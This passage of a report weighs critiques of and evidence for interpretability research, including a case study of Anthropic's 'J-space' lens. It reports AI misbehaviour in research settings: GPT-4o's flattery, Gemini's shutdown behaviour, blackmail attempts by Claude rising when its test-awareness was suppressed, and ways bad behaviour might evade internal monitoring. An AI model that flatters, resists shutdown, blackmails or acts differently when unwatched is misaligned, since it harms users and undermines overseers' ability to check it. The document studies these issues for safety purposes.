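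Hendrycks and Hiscott attribute interpretability's disappointments to the complexity of models. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and drivers often can't explain why they chose one parking space over the next. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, about a billion times the size of a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, a far smaller model could probably do the same job. A longer summary would still leave out rare cases, which carry many of the risks.

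The argument about size rules out a short explanation of everything a model does, but not of a single behaviour. For example, a couple of hundred neurons were enough to control Llama's choice between "has" and "have". The argument about rare cases is harder to answer, because an explanation that covers only typical inputs is little help in finding the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend *representation engineering*, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons, and which Hendrycks helped to develop. They therefore object to building up explanations from small parts, not to studying models' internals. Representation engineering also needs the tests that other methods have faced, because changing a pattern can steer a model even if the model doesn't normally use it.

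*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) made a broader attack. It argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it". Its main target was *enumerative safety*, the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and check for dangerous ones. Segerie objected that a feature isn't dangerous by itself. A model with a feature that responds to pictures of guns may be dangerous or may just be good at recognizing guns. A model could also be disposed to deceive people without yet having any plan to do so, in which case researchers would find no deceptive thought.

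Segerie admitted to erring toward overly strong claims, but later results have supported some of them. Segerie predicted that if DeepMind discovered deception in a model, ordinary prompting would probably deserve more credit than interpretability. DeepMind's team explained Gemini's shutdown behaviour without looking at activations, and the best tool in *AuditBench* used only text. The experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested is a partial exception, because it relied on changing activations.

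Critics also charge that mechanistic interpretability repeated the errors of explainable AI, the older work on tools such as saliency maps. Hendrycks and Hiscott come close to saying this when they write that "similar vulnerabilities" appear in methods for language models. The charge is partly fair. Researchers knew by 2018 that a method can give similar results on trained and random networks, but they did not show until 2025 that common scores for SAEs have this problem in large language models. However, Bricken and colleagues did run the comparison when they introduced their SAEs in 2023, though their test was too narrow because it covered only a one-layer model.

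### The case for maturation

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers the argument from complexity by pointing out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. They should therefore be easier to understand than living things, whose complexity hasn't discouraged biologists, Potts argues. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that the explanations will be short enough to use.

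Potts has stronger evidence that interpretability can improve models. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a better image classifier. The discovery of *induction heads*, attention heads that continue repeated patterns, later led to better *state space models*, an alternative to transformers. Potts also counts informal analysis of how networks learn and fail as interpretability, and this broad definition makes successes easier to find.

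On safety, Potts concedes, "I still don't have a success story to point to". When GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit that caused it. To assess a model's risks, Potts would put most of the near-term work into trying to make it misbehave, but would also invest in interpretability for when such tests stop being enough.

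Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was much more confident in April 2025. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. Anthropic also set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That goal still looks distant, given how often the agent in *AuditBench* missed hidden behaviours.

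Another argument for maturation is that most corrections came from people who develop or use these methods. Nanda, for example, co-wrote both the study of how activation patching depends on its set-up and the DeepMind post on the weaknesses of SAEs. Researchers also reuse tests developed for earlier methods. They have applied the random-weights test for saliency maps to probes and SAEs, and adapted control tasks for probes to reasoning models. Tests developed for a method that failed can therefore make the next method easier to check.

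### How quickly corrections came

The table below is this report's own reading of the record, not published data, and others could reasonably choose different dates or outcomes. "Narrowed" means people still use the method but the evidence supports smaller claims. "Repaired" means researchers found a way to fix the main fault.

| Method | Spread from | Main correction | Lag (years) | Who made it | Outcome |
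|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided BackProp | 2014 | 2018 | 4 | Adebayo and colleagues | Narrowed |
| Feature visualization | 2015 | 2023 | 8 | Geirhos and colleagues | Narrowed |
| LIME | 2016 | 2020 | 4 | Slack and colleagues | Narrowed |
| Probes | About 2016 | 2019 | 3 | Hewitt and Liang | Narrowed |
| SHAP | 2017 | 2020 | 3 | Slack and colleagues | Narrowed |
| Influence functions | 2017 | 2020 | 3 | Basu and colleagues | Repaired |
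| Neurons named after their top examples | 2017 | 2021 | 4 | Bolukbasi and colleagues | Narrowed |
| Contrast-consistent search | 2022 | 2023 | 1 | Farquhar and colleagues | Narrowed |
| Locating facts by patching | 2022 | 2023 | 1 | Zhang and Nanda | Repaired |
| Neuron labels written by GPT-4 | 2023 | 2023 | 0 | Huang and colleagues | Narrowed |
| Sparse autoencoders | 2023 | 2025 | 2 | Smith and colleagues | Narrowed |

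The median lag before the main correction was four years for the seven methods that spread between 2014 and 2017, and one year for the four from 2022 and 2023. All four newer methods received their main correction within two years, but none of the older ones did.

This is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. By the end of 2026, a method from 2023 can have a lag of at most three years, so an error that takes eight years to find can't be in the table yet. The table includes only episodes in which something went wrong, so it can't show what share of methods fail, and it leaves out any recent method whose faults nobody has found. The lags also depend on which work counts as the correction. Morcos and colleagues questioned the importance of easily named neurons in 2018, and treating their work as the correction would cut the lag for that episode from four years to one.

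Researchers have not completely abandoned any of these methods. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) presents new work on SAEs and calls them "a valuable tool", even though they did poorly in many comparisons in 2025. This may mean that most methods contain something worth keeping. But the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues found that people also keep using methods because they are popular.

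The surviving claims apply to larger models but are more modest about completeness. In 2022 the best-known circuit was in GPT-2 small. By 2026 researchers were running similar interventions on commercial Claude models. Influence functions can now predict the results of retraining a model with two billion parameters, although they failed on much smaller networks in 2020. But DeepMind's team gave up on complete reverse-engineering, and many users of SAEs no longer expect a full list of a model's concepts. Researchers can now support more claims about large models, but these claims cover only a small part of what the models do.

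### The J-space as a test case

A prominent claim from July 2026 shows how far testing has come. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report that Claude has a small set of internal representations, the *J-space*, that it can put into words and use for silent reasoning. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available across the human brain.

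To find it, they measure how a small change to an activation h in a middle layer affects the final layer's activation at the same token and later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 pieces of text:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The model's last step multiplies the final activation by a matrix W to score every token. Each row of WJ is therefore a direction in the middle layer that tends to make the model output a particular token, now or later. The *J-lens* lists the tokens whose directions are most active, and the J-space consists of combinations of a few such directions, usually no more than 25. If J changed nothing, the J-lens would be the same as the logit lens.

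One prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activation, Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5.

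The claim has already faced several of the tests that exposed earlier methods:

- *Simple baselines.* The J-lens found known intermediate steps more often than the logit lens on all six kinds of prompt tested, though sometimes only by a modest margin.
- *Further interventions.* The "spider" direction might have worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8". But swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer. Removing the ten most active J-lens directions at each token also reduced accuracy on two-step questions, to almost zero at the strongest setting. It hardly affected simpler tasks such as judging sentiment.
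- *Measuring the remainder.* The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. To test the rest, the researchers represented each intermediate concept without using the J-lens and split that representation in two. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the much larger part outside it. The 28 per cent fell to 6 when they kept the concept's J-space activity fixed.

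These results are good evidence that the J-space matters for some silent reasoning. The evidence that it works as a general workspace is more mixed. In one experiment, the researchers made the same swap, such as China for France, in questions about a country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer, rising to 101 when the swaps were made at double strength.

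Nanda has also tested the claim outside Anthropic, using Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The experiments appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of comments on the paper that Anthropic invited. Nanda considers the core claims replicated. The results for multilingual prompts held up, but those for poetry and arithmetic did not, perhaps because Qwen is a weaker model or because of mistakes in the replication. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, but the result leaves open a simpler explanation for Qwen, that related words such as "France" and "Paris" have similar directions.

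Some important tests remain. Gurnee and colleagues used random directions as controls but kept the trained weights, so these controls can't show what the lens would produce on a network with random weights. Their swaps might also use pathways that are normally idle. This risk should be lower than with DAS, because nobody tunes a J-lens direction to give the right answer on the task, but Liu and Chen did not publish their method for detecting such pathways until two months after the J-space paper.

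The method's value for safety is less certain than its scientific interest. In a test that tempted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail someone, Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs, apparently because Claude no longer recognized the test. Nanda points out that removing the directions may only have stopped Claude from writing that it was being tested, which would affect what it wrote next. Nanda expects the J-lens to suggest useful hypotheses but give many false alarms.

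Gurnee and colleagues don't think watching the J-space is enough to monitor a model. A well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the J-space, and a plan without a one-word name might not show up clearly in it. They also take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. Public discussion was less careful. *J-Space* (2026), a post on the AI platform Hugging Face, mentions headlines claiming that Anthropic had found consciousness.

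### What would change people's minds

Much of the disagreement is about whether partial understanding is enough for safety. Amodei argues that every advance helps diagnose some problems, so success isn't all or nothing. Segerie doubts that a list of parts can reveal a danger that arises from how they interact. Sceptics should change their minds if interpretability repeatedly caught serious problems in ordinary models before release, after good behavioural tests had missed them. Finding planted problems is weaker evidence because training a model to have one may leave unusually clear traces. Optimists should become more doubtful if models that had passed thorough internal checks went on to cause harm, or if text-only methods kept outperforming interpretability as models improved.

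People also disagree about whether networks have compact explanations. Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied a small transformer trained on random walks through Manhattan. Other researchers had taken its navigation errors as a sign that it had no coherent map. Freitas found that it does represent streets and intersections, keeps track of its position and uses a kind of compass to reach its goal. It makes mistakes because its overlapping representations of different intersections interfere with one another.

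This is a partial answer to Hendrycks and Hiscott, because one fairly short explanation covers both the model's normal behaviour and its exceptions. But the network is small and does only one thing. A similar explanation would be much stronger evidence if it predicted a large language model's rare failures on inputs nobody had used to develop the explanation. If explanations had to grow about as fast as the models to stay accurate on rare cases, the sceptics' view would look right. The neuron measurements give some support to both views, since larger models needed more neurons for each token but a smaller share of their total.

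An explanation that lists hundreds of thousands of neurons would be useless to a person, but AI agents might be able to use it. Nanda reports that a coding agent replicated the J-lens "pretty well" from the paper, though people still needed to check its work. In *J-space, open models*, a researcher called Elie, who isn't an expert in the field, describes letting an AI agent run six follow-up experiments almost by itself. The experiments tested, among other things, when the J-space forms during training and whether it carries over between models. Elie wouldn't have had time to run them otherwise.

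Automated experiments could shorten the time between a claim and its correction, but they could also produce convincing mistakes faster than anyone can check them. Some of GPT-4's neuron labels were already convincing but wrong. Researchers could test whether agents are reliable by giving them a mixture of sound explanations and subtly wrong ones, including some that work only through planted pathways. Agents that caught nearly all the wrong explanations and rejected few sound ones would considerably strengthen the case for maturation. If they mostly approved whatever sounded plausible, automation would repeat a long-standing mistake in the field on a larger scale.
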